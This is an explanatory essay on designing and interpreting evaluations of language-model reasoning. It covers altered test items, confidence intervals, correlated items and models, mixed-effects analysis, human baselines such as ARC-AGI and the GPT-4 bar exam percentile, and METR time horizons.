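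Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models. Once they allowed for variants from the same template being related, only eight models showed a statistically significant change. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The results from Mirzadeh's 21 models are also not independent confirmations, because all the models answered the same 100 original problems. If those problems happened to have easy numbers, every model would tend to do worse on the variants.

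The reanalysis doesn't show that the other 12 models were unaffected, because a real drop of two or three points would be hard to detect with only 100 original problems. It also didn't examine the irrelevant remarks, so it gives no reason to doubt the largest effect in the original study.

Those models are now old, and the 2026 evidence on newer ones is mixed. Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles and removed the trick from each. In one of the originals, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. The better the models remembered a riddle, the worse they did on its altered version, which is strong evidence that remembering the originals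 interfered with their answers. However, the researchers ran every model without its extended reasoning mode, so the results may understate how well the models do when they reason for longer.

There is some evidence that extended reasoning helps. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new tasks based on Ullman's principles, since models could have seen his published examples in training. They found that reasoning models coped better with such alterations than other models. When Golikov and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting, scrambling the text reduced its accuracy by only 3% on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell by 8%, while two smaller open models lost about half of theirs.

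Changes to the substance of a task still cause large drops in scores. In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026), GPT-5.6 scored 96% on unaltered scientific tasks and lost 31 points when a task contained an invalid premise. When the researchers tampered with the data or statistical evidence, all eight models lost 34 to 53 points, although they progressed through the tasks almost as smoothly as before. *AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten leading models on multi-step tasks, each in a clean version and several altered ones. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64% on one set of clean tasks and would have looked equal without the altered versions, but Qwen lost almost three times as much as Hunyuan when the tasks changed.

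### When the altered item is harder for people too

A drop in score is evidence against a model's reasoning only if the altered problem is as easy and clear as the original. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic made the problems harder, because a model may choose the right steps and still get the arithmetic wrong.

An alteration can also test a different skill from the one intended. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the transparent-bag task in small steps to find out where models went wrong. They concluded that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognize what is in it. This is a gap in common sense, which is a different problem from being unable to reason about beliefs. *Understanding Large Language Models* adds that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag.

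Ambiguity is harder for a tester to notice, because she knows what she meant. Suppose she changes the bridge puzzle by lighting the bridge, so that nobody needs the torch, but still allows only two people on it at once. Sending the walkers across in pairs takes 12 minutes, but letting the next person step on as soon as someone steps off takes 10, and nothing in the puzzle forbids that. Fascendini and colleagues had the same problem when they planned to accept one answer per riddle, because some altered riddles had a second valid answer that used a trick. They switched to a more permissive scoring rule for their main results and reported that the findings held under both rules.

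Asking people is the best way to find out whether an item has become harder or less clear. Golikov and colleagues say a person with pen and paper could trivially decode their scrambled texts, but they report no test of this. Fascendini and colleagues did test people, who scored 50.5% on the original riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. The changes made the riddles easier for people, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain why the models' scores dropped. The evidence is less clear for the car wash question. Of the 10,000 people Opper asked, 71.5% said to drive, so more than a quarter gave the same answer that people mocked the models for giving.

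### How much 17 out of 20 can tell

A score of 85% on 20 puzzles is an estimate of how the model would do on all puzzles of the kind, and it needs a margin of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) makes the general case for reporting a confidence interval. A method for 95% intervals is one that, over many repeated tests, captures the true rate about 95% of the time. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small tests. With a score p of 0.85, n = 20 items and z = 1.96 (the standard value for 95%), the calculation is as follows:

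1. The centre is (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 0.946 ÷ 1.192 = 0.794.
2. The half-width is z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 1.96 × 0.0937 ÷ 1.192 = 0.154.
3. The interval is 0.794 ± 0.154, or about 64% to 95%.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of 69% to 101%. The upper limit is impossible because the formula works poorly for a small test with a high score.

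Even with 20 unrelated puzzles, the true success rate could plausibly be below two in three. If the puzzles are variants of one scenario, the uncertainty is much greater, because a model that solves one variant will probably solve the next. The correlation ρ between items measures this tendency. When ρ is 0, success on one variant doesn't help predict success on the others, and when it is 1, the model solves all of them or none.

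If every pair of n items has correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent items. Dividing n by that factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent items that would carry as much information. For 20 variants with a correlation of 0.5, it is 20 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9. Writing more variants at that correlation barely helps, since 100 of them would have an effective sample size of 1.98, and the limit is 2.

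If the puzzles come from several scenarios, the tester applies the same factor within each scenario. The table assumes a score of 17 out of 20, with a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same scenario and no correlation between different scenarios.

| How the 20 puzzles arise | Effective sample size | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 scenarios, one puzzle each | 20 | 64% to 95% |
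| 10 scenarios, two variants each | 13.3 | 59% to 96% |
| 4 scenarios, five variants each | 6.7 | 47% to 97% |
| 1 scenario, 20 variants | 1.9 | 24% to 99% |

The last interval rules out almost nothing, and it is only a rough guide because the formula isn't meant for samples of about two. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. If it were 0.2, the 20 variants would count as about four independent puzzles. A tester with one scenario can't estimate the correlation, because she has no other scenario to compare it with. It also isn't safe to assume that results from different scenarios are uncorrelated. Fodor (2025) notes in *Line Goes Up?* that models' results on different prompts within a benchmark are often highly correlated, partly because the prompts resemble one another.

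### Materials as a sample

Psychologists met this problem long before language models. Suppose a researcher times people reading 20 nouns and 20 verbs and finds that they read the nouns faster. With enough readers, she can be sure of the difference for those 40 words, but another 40 might reverse it. Recruiting more readers won't rule that out, because the words are a sample too, and she has only 20 of each kind. Długosz and colleagues trace the point to Clark, who in 1973 called the mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. In *The generalizability crisis* (2022), Yarkoni argued that researchers make the same mistake with the tasks, settings and experimenters in their studies.

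How many items a test counts as therefore depends on the claim. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) divides a study's conditions into fixed factors, which stay the same, and random factors, which stand for a wider range. A claim to generalize concerns only the random factors. If the puzzle-writer treats the bridge as fixed and the walking times as random, her 20 variants may count as nearly 20 items, but she can only make a claim about bridge puzzles. To make a claim about scheduling, she has to treat the scenario as random, so her 20 variants count as only one item.

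She can treat each scenario's score as one data point. Suppose she has four scenarios with five variants each, and the model gets 5, 5, 5 and 2 right. The total is still 17 out of 20. If the puzzles were independent, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) would be 8 points. Calculated from the four scenario scores of 100%, 100%, 100% and 40%, it is 15 points. She can also see from these scores that the model was weak on one scenario, which isn't visible in the total. In a larger test, she can do what Długosz and colleagues did and repeatedly resample whole templates at random, keeping each one's variants together, to see how much the result varies.

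The plan for 60 seating puzzles needs the same correction. If the puzzles are independent, a model that solves half of such puzzles on average has less than a 1% chance of passing. If they came from 12 scenarios with five variants each, a correlation of 0.5 between variants of the same scenario would reduce the effective sample size to 20 and raise the model's chance of passing by luck to roughly 7%. With 30 scenarios and two variants of each, that chance would be about 2%.

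## Testing more than one model, more than once

Results from one model describe only that model, even if the test has 30 scenarios. One success is enough to support an existence claim, that some model solved some problem at least once. A rate claim, about how often a model succeeds, requires repeated runs, and a claim about language models in general requires testing several.

### One checked success

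On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space, and an invariant subspace is a smaller, flat part whose points stay inside it under that rule. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator that has none.

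According to *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal research version of Claude found the argument on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and helped improve the writing. The company also published a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. In *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026), outsiders rebuilt the Lean proof, and it passed three separate checkers. They also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the more general Banach spaces, where the answer had been known since the 1980s.

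The test used one model and one problem, and Anthropic controlled every part of it, but none of that weakens the existence claim. Readers don't need a human baseline, because specialists had failed to settle the problem for decades. In 2013 two of them announced a proof of the opposite answer, then withdrew it over a gap they couldn't close. Readers also don't have to trust Anthropic's scoring, because anyone can rerun the checkers. The claim does need its conditions stated, however. On 5 November, while working on the proof, Claude read a construction from a recent OpenAI result on a related problem, which the paper credits.

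The proof doesn't show how often the model succeeds. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and the resulting proof would look the same as one from a model that succeeds every time. A company may also try many problems and publish only the solutions. Reporting the effort helps a little. For an earlier result on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had needed two sessions and 31 million output tokens (small units of text). This gives readers an idea of how much computation one success took, but to work out a success rate they would need to know how many comparable problems the model had tried.

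The checklist in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) limits an existence proof to what at least one model did at one specific time. Expecting the behaviour to recur, or attributing a capacity to the model, counts as generalizing. By this standard, "Claude settled the invariant subspace problem" is an existence claim, but "Claude can settle open problems about operators" is a generalization.

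### One failure

A single failure shows much less than a single success. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. Claude had only raised the proportion known to lie there from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof he had found with Claude, and that checking programs confirmed it. This time a mathematician was working with the model, which may also have been a newer version. Anyone who had concluded in August that Claude couldn't help to prove the hypothesis would have been proved wrong in November.

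A model can fail an ordinary puzzle by chance alone. If it fails a puzzle once, an exact 95% interval for its success rate on that puzzle runs from 0% to 97.5%. After ten failures in a row, the interval still runs from 0% to 31%.

The prompt may also cause a failure. Lin cites studies in which trivial changes, such as extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of examples, moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Or the tester may have left the model's extended reasoning off. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Readers of the other articles can't tell whether a failure reflects a limit of the model or happened because reasoning was off.

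The same audit shows how papers generalize one model's failure to all models. The median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time, by about 10 points on an index that combines many benchmarks. Yet an estimated 52.5% of the abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" in general. A reader of such an abstract could easily mistake an old model's score for the state of the art.

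### Repeating, recording and varying

The easiest improvement is to run every item several times with identical settings. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, in which researchers ran each task five times. It argues that repetition should be a basic requirement, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Suppose two models both score 70% on ten puzzles. One solves the same seven every time, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each puzzle in each run. A single run can't distinguish them. Over five runs, the number of puzzles solved every time is seven for the consistent model and, on average, fewer than two for the erratic one.

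Once the tester has logged the exact model version and provider, she can vary the reasoning effort, using at least a low and a high setting, and report the scores separately. GPT-5.4 had little trouble with Golikov and colleagues' scrambled problems at its highest setting, and a tester who tried only a low setting might have missed this.

Adding models is worthwhile only after that, preferably from other companies and from both the current generation and an older one. If only one company's models solve the puzzles, the result may reflect that company's training more than language models in general. If models from two years ago also solve them, the puzzles are probably a poor measure of recent progress. A design with three companies, two generations, two effort settings, 30 puzzles and five runs needs 1,800 answers, which is manageable for short puzzles that a program can mark.

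Few published studies come with enough of a record for anyone to repeat them. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, examined 85 articles from two software engineering conferences held in 2024. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models, and 18 of those seemed to come with complete, working code and data. Only five of the 18 were complete enough to run. The team partly reproduced two of the five and could not reproduce the other three.

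The widest gap was in a study of translating code between programming languages. It had reported a 79.9% success rate for translations from Python, but 15 reruns gave a 95% range of 45.6% to 55.3%. The original article did not specify which version of GPT-4 was used, so the team had to choose one. The difference could come from the version, the software that the team had to rebuild, or a mistake in the original work, and the missing version number makes it hard to tell which.

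Missing or incomplete code and data ruled out 50 of the 85 articles before anyone could test the model's behaviour, so these counts don't mean that most published results are false. In one of the two partly reproduced studies, 25 of 32 results fell within the range of the reruns, and the others were close. But better record-keeping can't help when a company retires a commercial model, and at least four of the 18 promising studies relied on models that OpenAI had since retired.

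The reruns also show how misleading a single run can be. In one study of how well a model detects security flaws, precision (the share of its warnings that were correct) ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 runs of the same setup. Accuracy, calculated from the same answers, stayed between 50% and 54%.

### Why ten models may count as two or three

Adding models to a test helps less than it would if the models were independent. Developers train them on much of the same text, use similar methods and tune them against the same benchmarks. They also train some models directly on another model's answers, which is called distillation.

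Different models tend to make the same mistakes. On one leaderboard that *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) analysed, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

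The formula for effective sample size applies to models as well as puzzles. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine models from seven families, and *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) used 32 models; each set was equivalent to about two independent models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels, measured an error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families. With those correlations, ten models from one family would count as 1.7 independent models, and ten from ten families as 2.5.

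These studies mostly had models classify or judge text, so the exact figures may not carry over to reasoning puzzles. Choosing models from different companies may not help much either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates and found that models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than the rest. All 15 tended to err on the same items in the same direction. According to the paper, features of the items or errors in the answer key could produce this pattern, just as shared training could. So when every model misses the same puzzle, a tester should check the key and the wording before drawing conclusions about language models.

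As with the 100 original problems behind GSM-Symbolic, testing more models on the same puzzles does not make up for having too few puzzles.

### Separating items, runs and models

A score can change if the tester picks different items, runs the model again, or picks a different model. Which of these matters depends on what the score is supposed to represent. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the questions that could have been in the set.

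The arithmetic is simple for a single model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to differences between runs. Call these V(items) and V(runs), and suppose that a test has N independent items with K runs of each:

- the standard error of generalized accuracy is √((V(items) + V(runs) ÷ K) ÷ N)
- the standard error of benchmark accuracy is √(V(runs) ÷ (K × N)), because the items are fixed.

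Suppose a model's true average is 70%. The total variance of a single answer is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If 60% of that comes from differences between puzzles, V(items) is 0.126 and V(runs) is 0.084.

| Puzzles × runs | Standard error, benchmark accuracy | Standard error, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 1 | 6.5 points | 10.2 points |
| 20 × 5 | 2.9 points | 8.4 points |
| 20 × 50 | 0.9 points | 8.0 points |
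| 100 × 1 | 2.9 points | 4.6 points |

Running each of the 20 puzzles fifty times shows almost exactly how the model does on those puzzles, but adds little evidence about puzzles of that kind in general. With a budget of 100 answers, the tester would learn much more about that kind of puzzle by writing 100 puzzles and running each once than by running 20 puzzles five times each. The assumed 60% for the items' share of the variance also tends to overstate the value of repetition. On a coding benchmark, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that this share, which equals the correlation between runs of the same item, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the model. At 0.95, a second run of the same item adds almost no information about the wider class.

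Keller and colleagues go further and fit a generalized linear mixed model. "Model" here means a statistical equation, not an AI system. The simplest version treats each group of results as deviating from an overall average by some random amount. In defence testing, as Mobility Engineering Tech's *The Purpose of Mixed-Effects Models in Test and Evaluation* explains, the groups might be days, and the method lets analysts allow for good and bad days and still generalize beyond the few days they observed. In an AI test, the groups are questions. A basic equation of this type is:

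log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − d

Here p is the chance that an AI system answers a question correctly, a is the system's ability and d is the question's difficulty. The left-hand side, called the log-odds, can take any value, whereas p must stay between 0 and 1. The analyst estimates a separate ability for each system but assumes the difficulties follow a bell curve centred on zero. The spread of that curve shows how much the questions differ in difficulty.

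For example, a system with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance on a question of average difficulty (d = 0) and a 38% chance on a hard one (d = 2). Its generalized accuracy is the average of p over the whole curve, which is a little over 70% if the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2. This is lower than 82% because hard questions reduce the average by more than easy ones raise it.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge questions in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In such a pair, one model did better on the benchmark's questions, but there was not enough evidence that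 it would do better on similar ones. The mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but it required more assumptions about the data.

The method can also reveal differences that an average hides. A group of models scored about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about a table of penguins and the other asking whether arguments were logically valid. The models were more consistent when repeating a single penguin question than a single logic question, but their performance varied more from one penguin question to the next. Adding questions is therefore the better use of a testing budget for the penguin problems, while repeated runs are relatively more useful for the logic problems.

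Generalized accuracy extends the claim to new questions but not to new AI systems. To extend it to new systems, the analyst has to treat the systems as a sample too and estimate how much they vary. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) did this with models from seven providers that scored the same texts. On average, only 34.4% of the variation in a score came from differences between the texts. The rest came from differences between the providers' models and from variation specific to a particular model and text. A researcher who used only one of those models could easily have mistaken its scoring tendencies for properties of the texts.

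Estimating how much scores vary between models takes more models than most small tests include. With three independent models, the 95% interval for the standard deviation between models runs from about half to six times the estimate. With ten, it runs from about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. Both intervals understate the uncertainty if the models are related. A tester with three models should list their scores separately and not treat them as a sample of all language models.

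At some point, however, adding more models helps little. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analysed results from 54 models and found that leaving out any one of them barely changed the breakdown of the variation, while leaving out an informative benchmark changed it more. The paper recommends that evaluators who already have a reasonably diverse group of models put further effort into better benchmarks and repeated tasks.

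### When the question is about one model

Someone could object that all this is unnecessary when the question concerns a single model. A hospital that wants to use a particular model to schedule its operating theatres needs to know how well that model does the job, which it can't learn from the scores of 20 others. If a company says that its model never reveals a password, one verified counterexample refutes the claim.

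The objection is right about the choice of model. A claim about one system doesn't require testing others, so variation between systems adds no uncertainty to it. But results still vary between problems and between runs, so the hospital needs many scheduling problems and should run at least some of them more than once, with the prompt and settings it will use in practice. A second model can still be useful for comparison. If a much weaker model also solves 95% of the problems, the test is probably too easy to show whether the chosen model can handle a difficult week.

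Such a claim also has to include the model version it covers. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of models that review scientific papers, notes that Anthropic released five versions of its Opus model between February and September 2026. The study recommends reporting the version and rechecking any score threshold for each new one. The hospital would therefore need to keep a set of scheduling problems in reserve and run them again before switching to the next version.

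## Testing people on the same materials

The hospital can use its reserved problems to test whether a new version of the model schedules better than the old one. To learn whether either version does better than the staff who plan the theatres now, it also has to give the staff the same problems and mark their answers in the same way.

### When a claim needs people

A human baseline shows how hard the items are for a particular group of people. Claims that a model is "human-level" or "superhuman" depend on one. So do vaguer claims, such as that a model "reasons well", because most readers judge "well" by what they think a person could do.

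Other claims, like the one about the invariant subspace problem, need no human baseline. A tester can show that one model solves more puzzles than another by testing only those two models. A hospital that rejects any schedule that puts a surgeon in two theatres at once can count the violations. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' chemical and biological abilities, also allows for missing human baselines. It asks developers to explain why a human comparison would be inappropriate or infeasible, and to offer another reference point, such as expert judgement or the scores of earlier models.

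### Which people, how many and at what pay

Who should take the test depends on the claim. A tester needs untrained members of the public to show that her puzzles are easy for anyone but hard for models, and people who do a particular job to show that a model could do it. The choice can change the conclusion. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. An employer's standard is not quite a human baseline, since real employees might fall short of it.

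The people tested should not include the researchers, who know the items too well. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) make this a rule in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*. They found published baselines that fell well short of their other rules. One claim that a program had beaten people at classifying images was based on a single human annotator. For a well-known set of language tests, they could find little about how many people took part or how much their scores varied.

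Testing more people gives a more precise estimate of the average score in the group they represent. Suppose people's scores on 20 puzzles have a standard deviation of 3. If five people average 14, the 95% interval for the group's average runs from about 10 to 18, which is too wide to be useful. With 30 people, it runs from 12.9 to 15.1. Going from 30 to 100 people narrows it by only about half a point on each side, so adding puzzles improves a small test more than adding people beyond 30.

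Recruitment and pay affect how hard people try. People working online may be distracted, so Cowley and colleagues suggest attention checks, a few very easy items, and a minimum record of acceptable past work. They also recommend a small pilot to check that the instructions are clear and the pay is fair. Paying for correct answers helps, but it can also affect which questions people attempt. In the human tests for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, people received $115–150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per correct answer. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that someone who wants to earn the most in a fixed time should skip the hard puzzles. A tester can avoid this by giving everyone the same number of puzzles and enough time to finish them.

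### Matching the conditions

People and models should get the same items and the same instructions, including any worked examples. If the model can run code, people should have a computer, and if people have pen and paper, the model should have room to write out its reasoning. The number of attempts must also match, because comparing a model's best of three with people's first answers would give the model an unfair advantage.

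Time is harder to match because a model may write in seconds what takes a person an hour. A tester can at least give people enough time that few run out, record how long each person took, and report the model's reasoning setting.

Someone who already knows the bridge puzzle will answer from memory, so the tester should ask about this afterwards and report the scores with and without those people. People also learn as they go. By the twentieth puzzle they have practised on 19, whereas a model that starts a new conversation for each puzzle has had no practice. Randomising the puzzle order for each person prevents practice from favouring particular puzzles, but practice still affects the average score. To address this, the tester can compare only people's first few answers with the model's, or let the model work through all 20 puzzles in one conversation.

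The tester should include the rules for excluding people in her plan. Suppose 30 people average 14, and five of them failed an attention check and average 8. Dropping those five raises the human average to 15.2, which is reasonable if she set the rule in advance. But she should treat the model's failures in a similar way. If she drops inattentive people but marks every badly formatted reply from the model as wrong, she biases the comparison in people's favour.

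Finally, the same scoring rule should apply to the people and the model, and the scorer should not know which answers came from which. For short puzzles, the tester can ask for a final answer in a fixed form, then shuffle all the answers into one list. Longer answers are harder to disguise because models and people write differently.

### When only the people had practised

A study of grammar shows how much a mismatch can matter. In the sentence "The dogs that the girl walks are brown", "girl" and "walks" sit between "dogs" and its verb, "are". In a longer version, "The dogs that the girl near the trees walks are brown", "walks" still has to agree with "girl", but "trees" is now closer to it. Lakretz, Desbordes and Hupkes (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, tested four language models on sentences of both kinds. The models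 were almost perfect on the short kind but below chance on the long kind, where they chose the wrong verb form more than half the time.

The people in this research did better than the models, but they had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models saw the sentences without any introduction. Another researcher, Lampinen, repeated the comparison with a few worked examples in the models' prompt, as a rough equivalent of the people's training. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024), the models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced.

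The human scores are also less impressive than they look. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that even the trained people scored near chance on their first hard sentences. A few examples were enough to reverse the original contrast between models and people, so Lampinen's result removes the evidence for it, but doesn't show that they process grammar in the same way.

### When identical treatment is unfair

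Identical conditions can put either people or the model at a disadvantage. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, approaches this problem with the distinction linguists make between competence, the knowledge or capacity a system has, and performance, what it does on a particular occasion. For example, babies drop toys as if they didn't know that things fall. But they stare longer at an object that floats in mid-air, so the dropping probably reflects poor hand control rather than ignorance of gravity.

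Firestone argues that researchers should allow for such obstacles in machines as well, and describes three ways to do so. Researchers can limit the machine as people are limited, limit people as the machine is limited, or give each a version of the task that suits it. In one of his examples, an image-recognition program that had to choose from a fixed list of labels called a pattern of grey bars a "crossword puzzle". The answer seems less absurd given that restriction, and when people also had to choose from such labels, they agreed with the program more often than chance would predict.

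Sometimes the only option is to adapt the task to each group. A study of how rewards affect learning might give stickers to children and money to adults, because giving money to both groups would test different things in each. Similarly, people may solve a puzzle best from a diagram and a language model from text. The tester can then use both forms, as long as they contain the same information and she reports the difference.

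Not everyone accepts that the distinction applies to language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Katzir, who holds that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. His view has some merit, because tiredness and slips of the tongue are clearly separate from what a person knows, and it is less obvious what their equivalent would be in a model. Accepting the distinction also risks letting a model's defenders find a new excuse for every failure.

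A dispute about analogies shows the difficulty. Models did as well as average people at completing letter patterns such as "ABC becomes ABE, so MNO becomes what?", but got worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Millière and Rathkopf report that one group took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions, which models did badly without a tool. People also have to track positions, but they can look back at the shuffled alphabet.

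Firestone's approach requires researchers to test the suspected obstacle, so it doesn't excuse every failure. He accepts that one group of image-recognition networks lacked the ability to judge whether two shapes are the same. The task had only two possible answers, people did better than the networks, and no obvious feature of the images favoured people. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. His cases come almost entirely from vision, but the method can be used elsewhere. If counting is the suspected obstacle, a tester can give the model a counting tool and see whether its score improves.

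How much this matters depends on the claim. The hospital cares about performance, so a model that understands scheduling but garbles the output is no use to it. Someone who claims that models cannot reason by analogy is making a claim about competence, and has to first rule out obstacles to performance.

### Which human score to report

Even under matched conditions, "the human score" can mean the average score, the median, the best individual's score, or the share of items that at least one person solved. These figures can differ widely. For example, the ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard has listed the human score as 100%, although no individual is known to have achieved that.

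In each task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. For *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), Chollet, Knoop and colleagues tested 407 people in a conference room. They kept a task only if at least two people solved it, or part of it, within two attempts, so the human score of 100% results from how they chose the tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the report on the test's successor, describes the human testing as a way to ensure that every task was solvable.

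Several other human figures are available for the same test.

| Human figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 100% | Final tasks that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Average success rate per task after selection |
| 66% | Attempts that succeeded, as reported after selection |
| 62% | All attempts that succeeded, including on discarded tasks |
| 53% or lower | An outside estimate for the 120 tasks used to rank models |

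The lowest figure comes from the post on the human baseline. Its author read from a chart that about 4.8 people on average solved each of those 120 tasks, then divided by the nine or ten people who tried each task according to the launch announcement. That divisor is doubtful, because Chollet and colleagues state that between two and ten people tried each task, and their totals (13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids) work out at 7.3 attempts per grid. With 7.3 attempts, 4.8 successes would be 66%. The average is therefore probably between a half and two thirds, and in any case far below 100%.

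Whether a model outperforms people depends on which human score is used. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, which is close to the lowest estimate of the human average but only about half the highest human score. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, which is higher than every human average in the table but not the panel's score.

A panel's score also rises with its size. If each of nine people has a 53% chance of solving a task, independently of the others, at least two of them will solve it 99% of the time. Even a task that only one person in nine can solve has a 26% chance of being solved by at least two panel members. A fair comparison with the panel would be the share of tasks that at least two of nine models solve. To compare a model with a typical person, a tester should use the average or median individual score and report the best individual's score separately.

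### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A percentile also depends on who is in the comparison group. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found no official source for that percentile. The most likely source was a chart for people who took the Illinois bar exam in February. Most of them were retaking the exam after failing in July, and they scored much lower than the July group.

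Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and changed only the comparison group.

| Comparison group | Percentile overall | Percentile on essays |
|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90th | Not given |
| July test-takers | 68th | 48th |
| First-time test-takers | 62nd | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 48th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve, and a table in the article gives 45th instead of 48th for those who passed. Martínez also questioned how the essays had been graded, which could affect the score itself. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the researchers who ran the original test rejected the conclusion. The general point still holds, since the July and February groups certainly differed. The last row best shows how GPT-4 compared with practising lawyers. It was about average overall and weak on essays.

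GPT-4 is now an old model, so the episode says little about what current systems could do on the exam.

### Measuring tasks in human working time

A baseline can record how long people take as well as how often they succeed. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses people's times to measure the difficulty of tasks, mainly in software. Skilled contractors, with about five years of relevant experience on average, attempt each task with generally the same instructions and tools as the model. METR then runs the model six times per task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon means the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take these people two hours, not that it can work for two hours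 by itself.

The result depends on how METR summarizes the human times. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones. If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours, the geometric mean is four hours and the ordinary average is 4.7. A fourth person who gave up after ten hours would not count, although the failure suggests that the task takes longer than four hours. In a list of the method's limitations published by METR (2026), one of the method's main authors estimates that different conventions could change a time horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. Top engineers would also be faster than the contractors, which would make the tasks look shorter.

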